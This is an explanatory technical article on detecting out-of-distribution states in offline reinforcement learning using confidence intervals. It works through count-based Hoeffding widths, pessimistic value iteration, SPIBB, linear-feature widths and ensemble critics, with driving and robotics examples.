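# Detecting Out-of-Distribution States in Offline Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Intervals

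## Why an agent trained on fixed data acts unreliably in unfamiliar states

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that makes decisions in sequence) learns from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, without running new trials during training. It suits fields where trial and error is too expensive or endangers people. For example, a hospital can supply years of treatment histories, but it cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning.

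An agent trained on a fixed dataset will eventually meet situations that the dataset barely covers, called out-of-distribution (OOD) states, where its estimates may be badly wrong. One way to detect these states is to compute a confidence interval for something the agent estimates, such as future reward or the next state, and treat a wide interval as a warning. Whether this works depends on why estimates go wrong outside the data and on what the interval measures.

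### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a distribution of starting states, a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's goal is to find a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

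Two functions keep track of the return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. The value of an action now equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over next states s′ from the transition rule and next actions a′ from the policy. A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side using the current estimate of Q and stores the result as the new estimate. Jiang and Xie (2025) recall in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that if every backup uses the true average, each one multiplies the largest error over all states and actions by at most γ. Q-learning, a common variant, replaces the average over next actions with the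 maximum, and so estimates the value of acting as well as possible.

An offline agent cannot compute the true average because it has only a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′). Some behavior policy produced that data, perhaps a doctor, an older controller or a mixture of several, and the agent often has no description of it. What the agent can learn about a policy depends on coverage, which is how much data the dataset holds on the states and actions that matter to that policy. For example, a log of cautious driving covers a cautious policy well but a racing policy hardly at all.

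### How an overestimate spreads during training

Suppose a dataset records cautious drivers. One transition leads from a state s, with reward 0, to a state s′ just before a sharp bend. Every recorded driver brakes at s′, and braking there has a value of 5. A neural network that represents Q also outputs a value for accelerating at s′, because it outputs a value for any input. Say that value is 12, although accelerating would really cause a crash. With γ = 0.9, a Q-learning backup uses the larger value and assigns 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 to the earlier action, when the correct figure is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Another backup carries 9.7 one state further back. The error spreads to the values of actions that the drivers did take, and the policy learns to accelerate into the bend.

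Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The network can overestimate or underestimate the value of unseen actions, but maximization selects the overestimates. An agent that learns by live trials would soon accelerate into the bend, crash, and lower its estimate. An overestimate can even help such an agent by prompting it to explore. The offline agent never corrects its estimate because the fixed dataset contains no crash.

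Sparse data causes a milder form of the same problem. When the environment is random and the dataset has only a few examples of an action, the average over their next states can differ substantially from the true average. Training also weights errors by how often each transition occurs in the dataset, so the network may fit rare transitions poorly even if the learned policy would encounter them often.

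Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a standard algorithm called DDPG. In one experiment, two DDPG agents trained at the same time on the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other, the offline agent, did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Because the algorithm and data were the same, the gap must come from which agent chose the actions in the data. When trained on expert data, the offline agent soon drifted to actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates again diverged rapidly.

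*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same problem in Atari video games, where the agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves. When trained on data from a single behavior policy, the existing algorithms in the comparison performed worse than that policy. Levine and colleagues point to an exception, QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned robotic grasping from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further live training still improved it considerably. The Atari paper attributes the poor results to low data diversity, which would fit with QT-Opt's success. Diversity probably helps but isn't enough, since Fujimoto and colleagues also saw unstable value estimates on a deliberately varied dataset of one million steps.

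### How the agent leaves the data at deployment

Every state in these backups comes from the dataset, so only the action can be unfamiliar. Most research has therefore focused on OOD actions, and many algorithms keep the policy close to recorded actions or lower the values of unrecorded ones. Deployment adds a separate problem, because the agent can reach states that are not in the dataset.

Suppose every car in the driving data stays within half a metre of the lane's centre, and a gust pushes the agent's car a metre and a half to the side and leaves it at an angle to the road. The policy was never trained on that position, so the network has to extrapolate a steering command. If it steers too weakly, the car drifts further out, to a position even less like the data.

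*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways an agent can end up in an out-of-distribution (OOD) state. First, the policy may take an OOD action that leads there. Second, the environment may start the agent there, or its randomness may lead there after an ordinary action. Third, an outside disturbance, such as wind or a person in the way, may push the agent there. Completely suppressing OOD actions in training prevents only the first.

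Offline algorithms that guard against unfamiliar actions can still lead an agent into unfamiliar states. Mao and colleagues trained two such algorithms, CQL and TD3+BC, on data from a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, and collected 50,000 states from each learned policy. CQL penalizes the values of out-of-distribution actions, and TD3+BC keeps the policy close to recorded actions, yet both policies reached states outside the dataset, some with extremely low value. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional map of one task, and such maps distort distances, so it is better evidence that the drift happens than of how often it does.

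Small mistakes also accumulate. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem by Ross and colleagues about an easier problem, in which the dataset gives the best action for every recorded state and the agent only has to imitate it. Let ε be the agent's error rate on states like the recorded ones, and H the number of steps in a run. The best possible upper bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the agent can also obtain correct actions for the states its own policy visits, the bound improves to Hε. For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, H²ε is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, while Hε is one mistake in the whole run. The bounds differ because ε covers only familiar states. One mistake can take the agent to an unfamiliar state, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. These are worst-case figures, and the agent will make fewer mistakes in an environment that pushes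 it back toward familiar states.

### Three things that researchers call out-of-distribution

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers different problems, and a detector for one can miss another. An OOD action is one rarely or never taken at a state that the dataset contains, such as accelerating before the bend. An OOD state is one that the dataset covers too thinly for reliable estimates, such as the car's position after the gust. The transition rule can also change in a familiar state. For example, the car may be at the centre of the lane at an ordinary speed, but the road has iced over, so the usual touch of the brake now causes a skid.

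Mao and colleagues use a strict definition in which a state is OOD if the deployed policy can reach it and the dataset gives it zero density. With continuous measurements, almost no exact state ever recurs, so a working detector has to measure unfamiliarity by degree, based on how close and how numerous the recorded states are.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) note in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that earlier work never agreed on a definition of OOD execution, and they propose two categories on which they base their detector. In state-based OOD execution, the agent acts in states where its policy is highly uncertain. In environment-based OOD execution, the states and actions are the same as in training, but the transition rule or the rewards differ. The icy road belongs to the second category. They produced such cases in CartPole,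 a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, by changing gravity from its training value of 10 to values between 0.1 and 50.

Prashant and colleagues' first category, state-based OOD execution, is broader than the notion of an OOD state because it includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. For example, an agent may not know how a car handles at a speed that no driver ever recorded. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, which more data does not reduce. Even after ten thousand recorded crossings of a windy bridge, the agent cannot tell whether the next gust will come from the left or the right. Prashant and colleagues include both kinds because the agent cannot be sure of the outcome in either case. A method that looks for missing data should not flag the bridge, since it is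 unpredictable but already familiar from the data.

### What an interval measures

Statisticians use several kinds of interval, and only some of them separate uncertainty caused by a lack of data from other uncertainty. A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a procedure designed to capture the true quantity with a stated probability, such as 95%, over many repetitions of the data collection. The share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true quantity is its coverage rate, which is different from the coverage of the dataset. The probability describes the procedure because any single interval either contains the true quantity or does not.

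To build a Bayesian credible interval, the analyst starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantity, updates it with the data, and reports a range that holds 95% of the updated probability. If the starting distribution is poor, such intervals can contain the true value in well under 95% of repeated datasets. A prediction interval is a range for the next observation rather than for a fixed quantity, so it also accounts for the randomness of that observation.

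Braking distances show how much a confidence interval and a prediction interval can differ in width, measured here from the estimate to the interval's edge. Suppose that stops from 50 km/h scatter around their average with a known standard deviation of 2 metres. The 95% confidence interval for the average has a width of about 2 metres after 4 recorded stops and about 4 centimetres after 10,000. The 95% prediction interval for the next stop still has a width of about 3.9 metres after 10,000 stops, and more data would not noticeably narrow it, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. A detector that used the prediction interval would therefore keep flagging the windy bridge even after many crossings had been recorded.

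The quantity an interval covers matters as much as the kind of interval. The width of an interval around the value V(s) or Q(s, a) reflects how uncertain the agent is about the return from that state. An interval can also surround the prediction of a dynamics model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Both intervals have a separate width for each state the agent meets, so either can be used to flag unfamiliar states during a run.

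*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) also computes a confidence interval, but for a policy's overall return, averaged over starting states and everything that follows. It uses a static dataset and doesn't need to know the behavior policy. The method reweights the recorded transitions, with a limit on how far the weights may depart from equal, and finds the lowest and highest policy values that the permitted weights can produce. With the right limit, the interval's coverage rate approaches the stated level as the dataset grows, provided that the transitions are independent samples and some technical conditions hold. The interval can help decide whether to trust the policy at all before deployment. But because the method gives only one interval per policy, it cannot show which state is unfamiliar. If rewards are bounded, a state that the policy reaches once in ten thousand runs barely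 changes the average, however badly the agent acts there.

A return interval can widen even when every state is familiar. Jiang and Xie describe an MDP with one state and two actions, where the behavior policy picks between the actions at random. A moderately large dataset contains everything needed to evaluate any policy. Importance sampling reweights whole recorded runs by how likely the new policy was to produce them. If that policy always picks the same action, the variance of the estimate still grows exponentially with the length of the run. For 20 steps, the largest weight is 2²⁰, about a million. The wide interval here comes from the estimation method.

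### From a wide interval to a warning

An agent can use confidence intervals to detect unfamiliar states before it acts. Having little data about a state leaves high epistemic uncertainty, which makes the interval wide, and the agent can measure that width. Levine and colleagues describe a family of methods that estimate the epistemic uncertainty of Q-values to detect a shift away from the data. Many of these methods also use the width for pessimism, choosing actions by the estimate minus the width.

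A detector uses a wide confidence interval as evidence that relevant data is missing. This inference can be wrong in both directions, because an interval can be wide despite sufficient data or narrow despite too little.

A wide interval can occur at a harmless state. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a state in which every action earns zero reward. If the choice of action also has no later consequences, caution there gains nothing, but the interval around the next-state prediction may still be wide. Prashant and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the current transition is common in the training data but the value estimate varies widely. They trace this to an unfamiliar later state, whose uncertainty spreads to the current one through value backups. An alarm would then be wrong as a label for the current state, but an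 operator might want it as advance warning.

The more dangerous error is a narrow interval at an unfamiliar state, which can arise when the model behind the interval has the wrong shape. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car needs about 5 metres to brake to a stop from 30 km/h and about 14 metres from 50 km/h. A straight line through those two points predicts about 37 metres at 100 km/h, but the true distance is about 56 metres because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Thousands of recorded stops at the lower speeds would make the line's interval narrow but leave it centred on the wrong number. In *Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, which covers intervals on a policy's return, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) separate sampling uncertainty, which comes from having finite data, from bias, which comes from a model that cannot represent the truth.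 They criticize earlier methods for measuring only one of the two. In their CartPole example, a larger network reduces the bias but increases the sampling uncertainty, so the model with the narrower sampling interval may well be the more biased one.

A value interval fails to detect a changed transition rule even when the model has the right functional form. Prashant and colleagues describe transitions that are improbable under the training environment even though the value estimator is confident. One explanation they give is that the estimator learned its variance in the training environment and has no input that reflects the new one. For example, a car in the centre of its lane can have the same recorded position and speed on an icy day as on a dry one, so an interval computed from those two values has the same width on both days.

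## Computing intervals from visit counts and features

When a task has few enough states and actions to list in a table, an agent can count how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset and use a standard inequality to convert that count into the width of a confidence interval. The meaning of a wide interval is clearest in this setting because no neural network is involved. Larger tasks need descriptive features instead of counts, which changes what a wide interval means.

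### A width from a count

Take a pair (s, a) that the dataset contains n times. Each of these transitions supplies one sample of the backup, r + γV(s′), and the agent estimates the true backup by averaging the samples. Suppose that the samples are independent, that each lies between 0 and B, and that the value function V does not depend on them. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of a large error:

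P(|average − true backup| > w) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nw² / B²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an error probability δ and solving for w gives the interval width for this one pair:

w = B · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

A detector needs reliable widths at many pairs, and if each of 100 intervals had a 5% chance of failing, about five would fail on average. The union bound offers a way to control this. The probability that at least one of M intervals fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so allowing each interval only δ/M keeps the total at δ or below. The width becomes

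w = B · √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

A task with 50 states and two actions has 100 state-action pairs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, values and backups lie between 0 and 10. With a total error probability of 0.05, the width is about 20.4/√n. A pair with 25 visits has a width of 4.1, and a pair with 400 visits has a width of 1.0. If the designer tolerates a width of 2, a pair needs 104 visits. With four visits or fewer, the formula gives a width greater than 10, the whole range of possible values, so the interval is no more informative than it would be with no visits.

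The union bound widens the intervals slowly as the number of pairs M grows, because M appears only inside a logarithm. The width would be 13.6/√n for a single pair and 29.6/√n for a million pairs. It depends mostly on the count and the range.

The condition on V is harder to meet because value iteration, which repeats the backup until the values settle, computes V from the same transitions that the agent then averages. If a lucky sample raised V at some next state, the next average uses the inflated value again. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) split the dataset so that each round of value iteration uses fresh transitions. They regard the split as necessary for their proof but not in practice. The alternative is an interval that holds for every possible V at once, which widens the interval by a factor of roughly √S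 for S states, or about 7 in the example.

### How one-step errors accumulate

The width above covers one backup, and the agent's value estimate rests on a chain of them. Let Q be the true optimal action-value function, let Q̂ be the solution of the same equation with averages from the data, and let E be the largest difference between the two. Even if the agent knew the true values of all next states, its averages could be off by w. It uses its own estimates of those values instead, which adds at most γE after discounting. So E ≤ w + γE, and therefore

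E ≤ w / (1 − γ)

The true value function is unknown, but it does not depend on the data, so this argument needs no data splitting.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the error in the value can be ten times the one-step width. If each of the 100 pairs had 400 visits, the bound on the value error would be about 10, which is too wide to exclude any value. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would require a width of 0.1, and so about 41,500 visits, for every pair. These bounds assume the worst case, in which the errors have the same sign at every step.

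A detector can use either the one-step width or an accumulated width. To accumulate widths under a fixed policy, the agent adds the one-step width at the current state-action pair to γ times the average accumulated width at the next pair. The one-step width is large only when there is little data for the current pair. The accumulated width can also be large because the policy is heading towards states with little data, so it can give advance warning.

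Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the samples, so it gives the same width to a pair whose outcome never varies and to one whose outcome is random. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) uses a tighter width, the sum of a term proportional to √(variance/n) and a term proportional to H/n, where H is the number of steps in a run. If the outcome is deterministic, only the H/n term remains, and the width shrinks much faster as the count n grows.

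Because of the constants in their algorithm, the variance-based width is smaller than Hoeffding's only with a lot of data. In a ten-step task with 100 pairs at each step, an error probability of 0.05 and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, the variance-based width is 3.8 at 400 visits, while Hoeffding's is about 1.2. At 100,000 visits, the variance-based width is 0.034 and Hoeffding's is 0.073.

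When the interval's width depends on variance, an alarm can reflect noisy outcomes as well as how rarely the dataset contains the state-action pair. At equal counts, a windy bridge gets a wider interval than a calm road, because estimating the average of noisier outcomes takes more data. The difference shrinks as the dataset includes more crossings, so the width still measures epistemic uncertainty.

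### From state-action pairs to states

These widths are for state-action pairs, but the detector has to classify states. For each state, it can use the width for the agent's chosen action, the average width under the agent's policy, or the smallest width over all actions.

Suppose the dataset contains a state just before a bend, with 400 recorded cases of braking and 4 of accelerating. In the running example, the interval for braking has a width of 1.0, and the interval for accelerating has the maximum width of 10. The agent's policy brakes with probability 0.8 and accelerates with probability 0.2, and the designer tolerates a width of 2.

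| Rule | Width | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action, when the agent brakes | 1.0 | No |
| Chosen action, when the agent accelerates | 10 | Yes |
| Average under the policy | 2.8 | Yes |
| Smallest over actions | 1.0 | No |

The smallest width best fits the definition of an OOD state because it is large only if the data is thin for every action, so it stays small even if the policy always accelerates here. The width of the chosen action is large in that case, but an alarm based on it does not distinguish an unfamiliar state from an unfamiliar action in a familiar state. A state's value under a policy is the average of its action values, so the average width bounds the error in the state's backup.

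A designer can use more than one of these widths. The chosen action's width can trigger the alarm, and the smallest width then indicates whether the state has an action that is well covered by the data and that the agent could take instead.

Another approach puts an interval around the value of acting as well as possible from the state. *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (Reboul and Halconruy, 2025) works backwards from the end of a run to compute an upper and a lower bound for each action's value. The state's upper bound is the highest upper bound among its actions, and its lower bound is the highest lower bound. If the value of braking is between 4 and 6 and that of accelerating is between 0 and 10, the state's value is between 4 and 10. If the data had limited the value of accelerating to between 0 and 3, the state's interval would run from 4 to 6, because accelerating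 could not be the best action. An unfamiliar action therefore widens the state's interval only if it might be the best choice.

Reboul and Halconruy designed these bounds to speed up later live training. They assume that the behavior policy reaches every state with at least some minimum probability, so no state is strictly outside the data. A detector cannot rely on this assumption, but the bounds remain valid if every unvisited state-action pair is given the full range from 0 to 10.

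### Value iteration with lower confidence bounds

Interval widths can also shape the policy during training, through pessimism. In the simplest case, there is one state and one decision. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the worse actions appears in the dataset only once and happened to give 1, an agent that picks the action with the highest average reward chooses it. More data on the best action does not prevent this. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size from 500 upwards, there is a problem in which the best action supplies over 90% of the data, yet this agent's expected loss is still close to 0.3.

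*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this effect spurious correlation because the agent's choice depends on the same chance errors that distort the averages. As with extrapolation error, taking the maximum selects overestimated values.

Subtracting the interval width from each action's estimate corrects the agent's choice in the example. With two actions and an error probability of 0.05, the width after one visit is 1.48, so the lucky action has a lower confidence bound (LCB) of 1 − 1.48 = −0.48. If the good action has 400 visits, its LCB is 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.43, so the agent chooses it.

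Rashidinejad and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions with an algorithm called VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. It subtracts a penalty b(s, a) in every backup:

Q(s, a) ← r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) ← max over a of Q(s, a)

Here r̂ is the average recorded reward, P̂ is the recorded frequency of each next state, and the sum runs over next states. The penalty has the Hoeffding form, a constant divided by √n.

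This algorithm needs only single-policy coverage, which means that the dataset covers the states and actions of one good policy. To measure coverage, let d(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the good policy spends at the state-action pair (s, a), and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the data. The single-policy concentrability coefficient C is the largest ratio d/μ over all pairs. If the good policy spends 10% of its time at a pair that makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 10. C is 1 if the good policy produced the data itself, and infinite if the data lacks a pair that the policy uses. Older theorems required a finite ratio for every possible policy, including bad ones.

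The argument that covering one good policy is enough has three steps, and it assumes that all the intervals hold. First, the selected policy's pessimistic value is no higher than its true value. Second, the good policy's pessimistic value is no higher than the selected policy's, apart from an error that vanishes with more rounds of value iteration. Third, the good policy's pessimistic value is below its true value by at most twice the discounted sum of the penalties along its path, once for the estimation errors and once for the deductions. So, apart from the vanishing error, the selected policy's true value is below the good policy's by at most the same amount. If each penalty is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, this loss is at most 2 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. Interval widths elsewhere do not affect the bound, because a thinly covered action can only look worse than it is.

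The coefficient C can exaggerate the difficulty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph by Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), also describes a clipped version, which caps d(s, a) at 1/S. Suppose that in the 50-state example the data is spread evenly, 1% on each pair, and the good policy spends half its time at one pair. The ordinary coefficient is 50. The clipped one is at most 2, because the cap is 2%, twice each pair's share of the data. Many of the same theorems hold with the clipped coefficient, which makes sense because a pair needs enough data for a good estimate however much time the policy spends there.

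Rarely visited pairs can matter as well. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, study tasks in which only the long-run average reward counts. For example, a robot might have to climb onto a track once and then run on it indefinitely, so that the climb takes up a vanishing share of the run. Zurek et al. use a hard example to prove that even unlimited data on the states where the policy ends up does not guarantee a good policy without some data on the states it only passes through, such as those in the climb. A limited number of these transitions is enough.

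These theorems bound the loss only from the starting states they assume, which limits their use for detection. If a gust pushes the car to the edge of the lane, where the good policy never goes, the interval there can have any width, and the theorems don't bound the loss from that point on. A detector therefore has to check the interval's width at that state.

The constants in the theorems are also far too conservative for alarm thresholds. VI-LCB's penalty contains a factor of 2,000 under the square root. In the 100-pair example with a million transitions and an error probability of 0.05, the algorithm splits the data into portions of only about 7,200 transitions each, but a pair needs about 26,000 visits in one portion before its penalty falls to 10. Every pair would therefore look completely unknown. The rate still carries over to practice, with the width shrinking in proportion to 1/√n.

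### Copying the baseline where counts are low

Another way to handle a low count is to stop optimizing the policy for that state-action pair. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes SPIBB, a method that starts from a baseline policy, usually the behavior policy, and departs from it only where there is enough data. For every pair with fewer than a threshold of N visits, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N visits.

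Suppose the baseline brakes with probability 0.6, coasts with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.1, and the dataset contains these actions 300, 150 and 3 times. With N = 10, accelerating keeps its probability of 0.1 regardless of its estimated value. The other 0.9 goes entirely to either braking or coasting. In a state with no data, the new policy is identical to the baseline.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline. An earlier result gives this guarantee when every pair has enough visits, and they extend it to datasets where some pairs have too few. For the 100-pair example, with an allowed shortfall of 1 and an error probability of 0.05, the earlier result requires about 3.4 million visits per pair, partly because it bounds the error in the entire distribution of next states rather than in one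 average. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), a follow-up that compares several versions of the method, uses a threshold of 10 in its experiments because that seemed the best compromise. A threshold in the millions would be safe, but the agent would copy the baseline almost everywhere and so hardly improve on it.

The experiments support the method at low thresholds that the theorem does not cover. Laroche and colleagues drew 100,000 random datasets for each setting and compared the algorithms by their average result and the average of their worst 1% of runs. SPIBB did better than existing algorithms on both measures. A looser variant may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it, so in the driving example it could reduce the 0.1 probability of accelerating to zero. This variant has no safety guarantee, but in the experiments it was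 safer than SPIBB and usually performed better.

SPIBB needs the baseline policy as an input, but the agent may not have it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for finite tasks in which the agent estimates the baseline from the recorded actions. The estimate can be accurate only in states with recorded actions, so it helps least in unfamiliar states.

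The count threshold in SPIBB is a simple detector, but it shapes the policy in advance instead of raising an alarm during a run. Its guarantee depends on how good the baseline is. If the recorded drivers handle the edge of the lane badly, an agent that copies them will too.

### Widths from features

Counting fails when states are continuous. Nearly every new state has a count of zero and therefore a confidence interval of maximum width, so a detector based on counts would flag almost all of them. One remedy is a pseudo-count, an estimated count in which visits to one state can also count toward similar states. Laroche and colleagues use pseudo-counts in a neural-network version of SPIBB. Another remedy is to describe each state-action pair by a list of features and learn how outcomes depend on them.

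Jin and colleagues call an interval width Γ(s, a) an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimated backup differs from the true backup by at most Γ(s, a) at every state-action pair and every time step simultaneously. The Hoeffding width with a union bound meets this definition if the value function does not depend on the samples. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, subtracts Γ in every backup, and its loss is at most twice the sum of Γ along the optimal policy's path. The argument is the same as for VI-LCB, and it works for any valid width, whether the width comes from counts or from something else.

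To obtain a formula, they assume a linear MDP. Each pair has a known feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries, and both the expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear functions of φ. The agent can then estimate the backup by linear regression, and the width is

Γ(s, a) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with Λ = I + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the recorded transitions for that time step, I is the identity matrix, and β is a scaling factor. The matrix Λ measures how much data lies in each direction of feature space. A pair has a small width if its features point in a direction that is common in the data. This is called the elliptical width because feature vectors with equal width form an ellipse.

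If every pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the formula reduces to a count. Yin and Wang note that the square root then equals 1/√n without the identity matrix. With the matrix, it equals 1/√(n + 1). The table of counts is therefore the special case in which data about one pair carries no information about any other.

### A narrow interval at a state that nobody recorded

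Suppose two features, the dry share and the wet share, describe the road under a braking car. The dataset contains 100 stops on a fully dry road, with φ = (1, 0), and 100 on a fully wet road, with φ = (0, 1). Then Λ has 101 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. The width for a fully dry or fully wet road is β · √(1/101), or about 0.100β.

Now the car meets a road that is half dry and half wet, with φ = (0.5, 0.5). The dataset contains no such road. The interval's width is β · √(0.25/101 + 0.25/101), or about 0.070β, which is less than the width for either road the drivers recorded. The interval is narrower because the linear model treats the expected outcome on the mixed road as the average of the outcomes on the dry and wet roads, and the average of these two independent estimates is more precise than either one.

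If the linear model is right, the narrow interval is correct and an alarm would be a mistake. But suppose the left wheels are on the dry half and the right wheels are on the wet half. The left side then grips better, and hard braking can spin the car, which happens on neither recorded road. The estimate would be badly wrong but the interval would still be narrow, as with the straight line fitted to braking distances.

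The reverse can happen if all 200 recorded stops took place on the half-dry, half-wet road. The width there is again about 0.070β, but the width for a fully dry road is 0.71β, ten times as large. The dataset shows the combined effect of the two surfaces but not how much each contributes. More stops on the mixed road would never bring the dry road's width below 0.707β. A warning on the dry road is therefore justified, even though every recorded stop involved some dry surface.

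These figures rank the roads but do not give absolute widths. In the theorem of Jin and colleagues, β equals c · d · H · √(ln(2dHK/ξ)), where K is the number of recorded runs and c is an unspecified constant. With two features, ten steps, 200 runs and ξ = 0.05, β is about 69c. The mixed road's width would then be about 4.9c on a scale of values from 0 to 10. Depending on c, that could be negligible or too wide to be informative, so a designer has to set the alarm threshold by other means.

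The elliptical width therefore measures how well the recorded data determines the outcome at a state if the linear model is true. Visiting a pair n times always keeps its width below β/√n, but a small width does not show that the data includes the pair. A designer who wants an alarm for every unrecorded kind of road therefore has to measure distance from the data separately. Neural networks learn their features during training, so there is no fixed φ to put into the formula, and practical detectors often use ensemble disagreement as a proxy for the width.

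## Estimating intervals with ensembles of value functions

Counts don't work for continuous states, and grouping similar states into cells helps only when each state has few measurements. If a robot's state has 17 measurements and the designer divides each into ten ranges, there are 10¹⁷ cells, and a dataset of a million transitions leaves nearly all of them empty. An ensemble of value functions needs neither counts nor the fixed features that the elliptical width requires.

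The agent trains N neural networks, called critics, to estimate Q from the same dataset, each starting from different random weights. Where the dataset has many transitions, the critics fit the same data and so produce similar values. Far from the data, their outputs depend on the initial weights and on how the networks extrapolate, so they usually differ. The agent uses the mean of the N outputs as its estimate of Q and their standard deviation in place of the interval width.

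Suppose five critics evaluate braking in two states. In the centre of the lane they output 41, 43, 42, 40 and 44. At the position after the gust they output 12, 61, 35, 80 and 22. The mean is 42 both times, so an agent that used only the mean would value braking equally in both states. The standard deviations are about 1.6 and 28, so subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives approximate lower bounds of 40.4 and 14.

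Five outputs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, typically off by about a third if the outputs are normally distributed. An 18-fold difference in spread between two states is clearly more than chance, but a 1.5-fold difference may not be.

Like counts, spreads are computed for state-action pairs. The smallest spread over all actions would again be the best sign of an OOD state, but with continuous actions, finding it requires a search. That search may return an action that is not in the dataset but for which the critics' estimates happen to be close.

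### The smallest critic as a lower bound

Many algorithms skip the standard deviation and use the smallest of the N outputs. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, explain why this acts as a lower confidence bound. If the outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is approximately

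E[min] ≈ m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)) · σ

Here π is the number 3.14159…, not a policy, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For N = 5, the fraction is 0.884 and the multiplier of σ is about 1.19; for N = 10, the multiplier is about 1.56. In the driving example, the formula predicts minimums of 40.1 and 8.5, and the actual minimums are 40 and 12.

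Pessimism therefore increases with the number of critics, but slowly. The multiplier on the standard deviation is 0.60 for two critics, 2.25 for 50 and 3.03 for 500. An algorithm that computes the standard deviation can use a multiplier of 3 with only a few critics.

A detector should use the gap between the critics' mean and minimum rather than the minimum alone, because the minimum can be low even when the critics agree, as when all five output about 12. The gap is 2 in the centre of the lane and 30 after the gust. An and colleagues measured this gap with ten critics on data from HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. Throughout training, it was much larger for random actions than for the behavior policy's actions at the same recorded states.

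### Larger ensembles and enforced disagreement

An and colleagues used the minimum in SAC-N, an extension of soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC trains a policy alongside two critics and gives the policy a bonus for varied actions. SAC-N trains N critics toward the same target, which consists of the reward, the discounted minimum of the critics' estimates at the next state, and the bonus. The policy chooses actions for which the lowest critic estimate is high.

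The SAC-N experiments used D4RL, a collection of offline datasets from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On data from a mediocre policy for the one-legged Hopper, SAC with two critics scored 0.8 and SAC-N with 500 critics scored 100.3. Averaged over 18 datasets, SAC scored 16.2, CQL 73.7 and SAC-N 84.5. SAC-N's results were leading in 2021, and later papers use the method mainly as a baseline.

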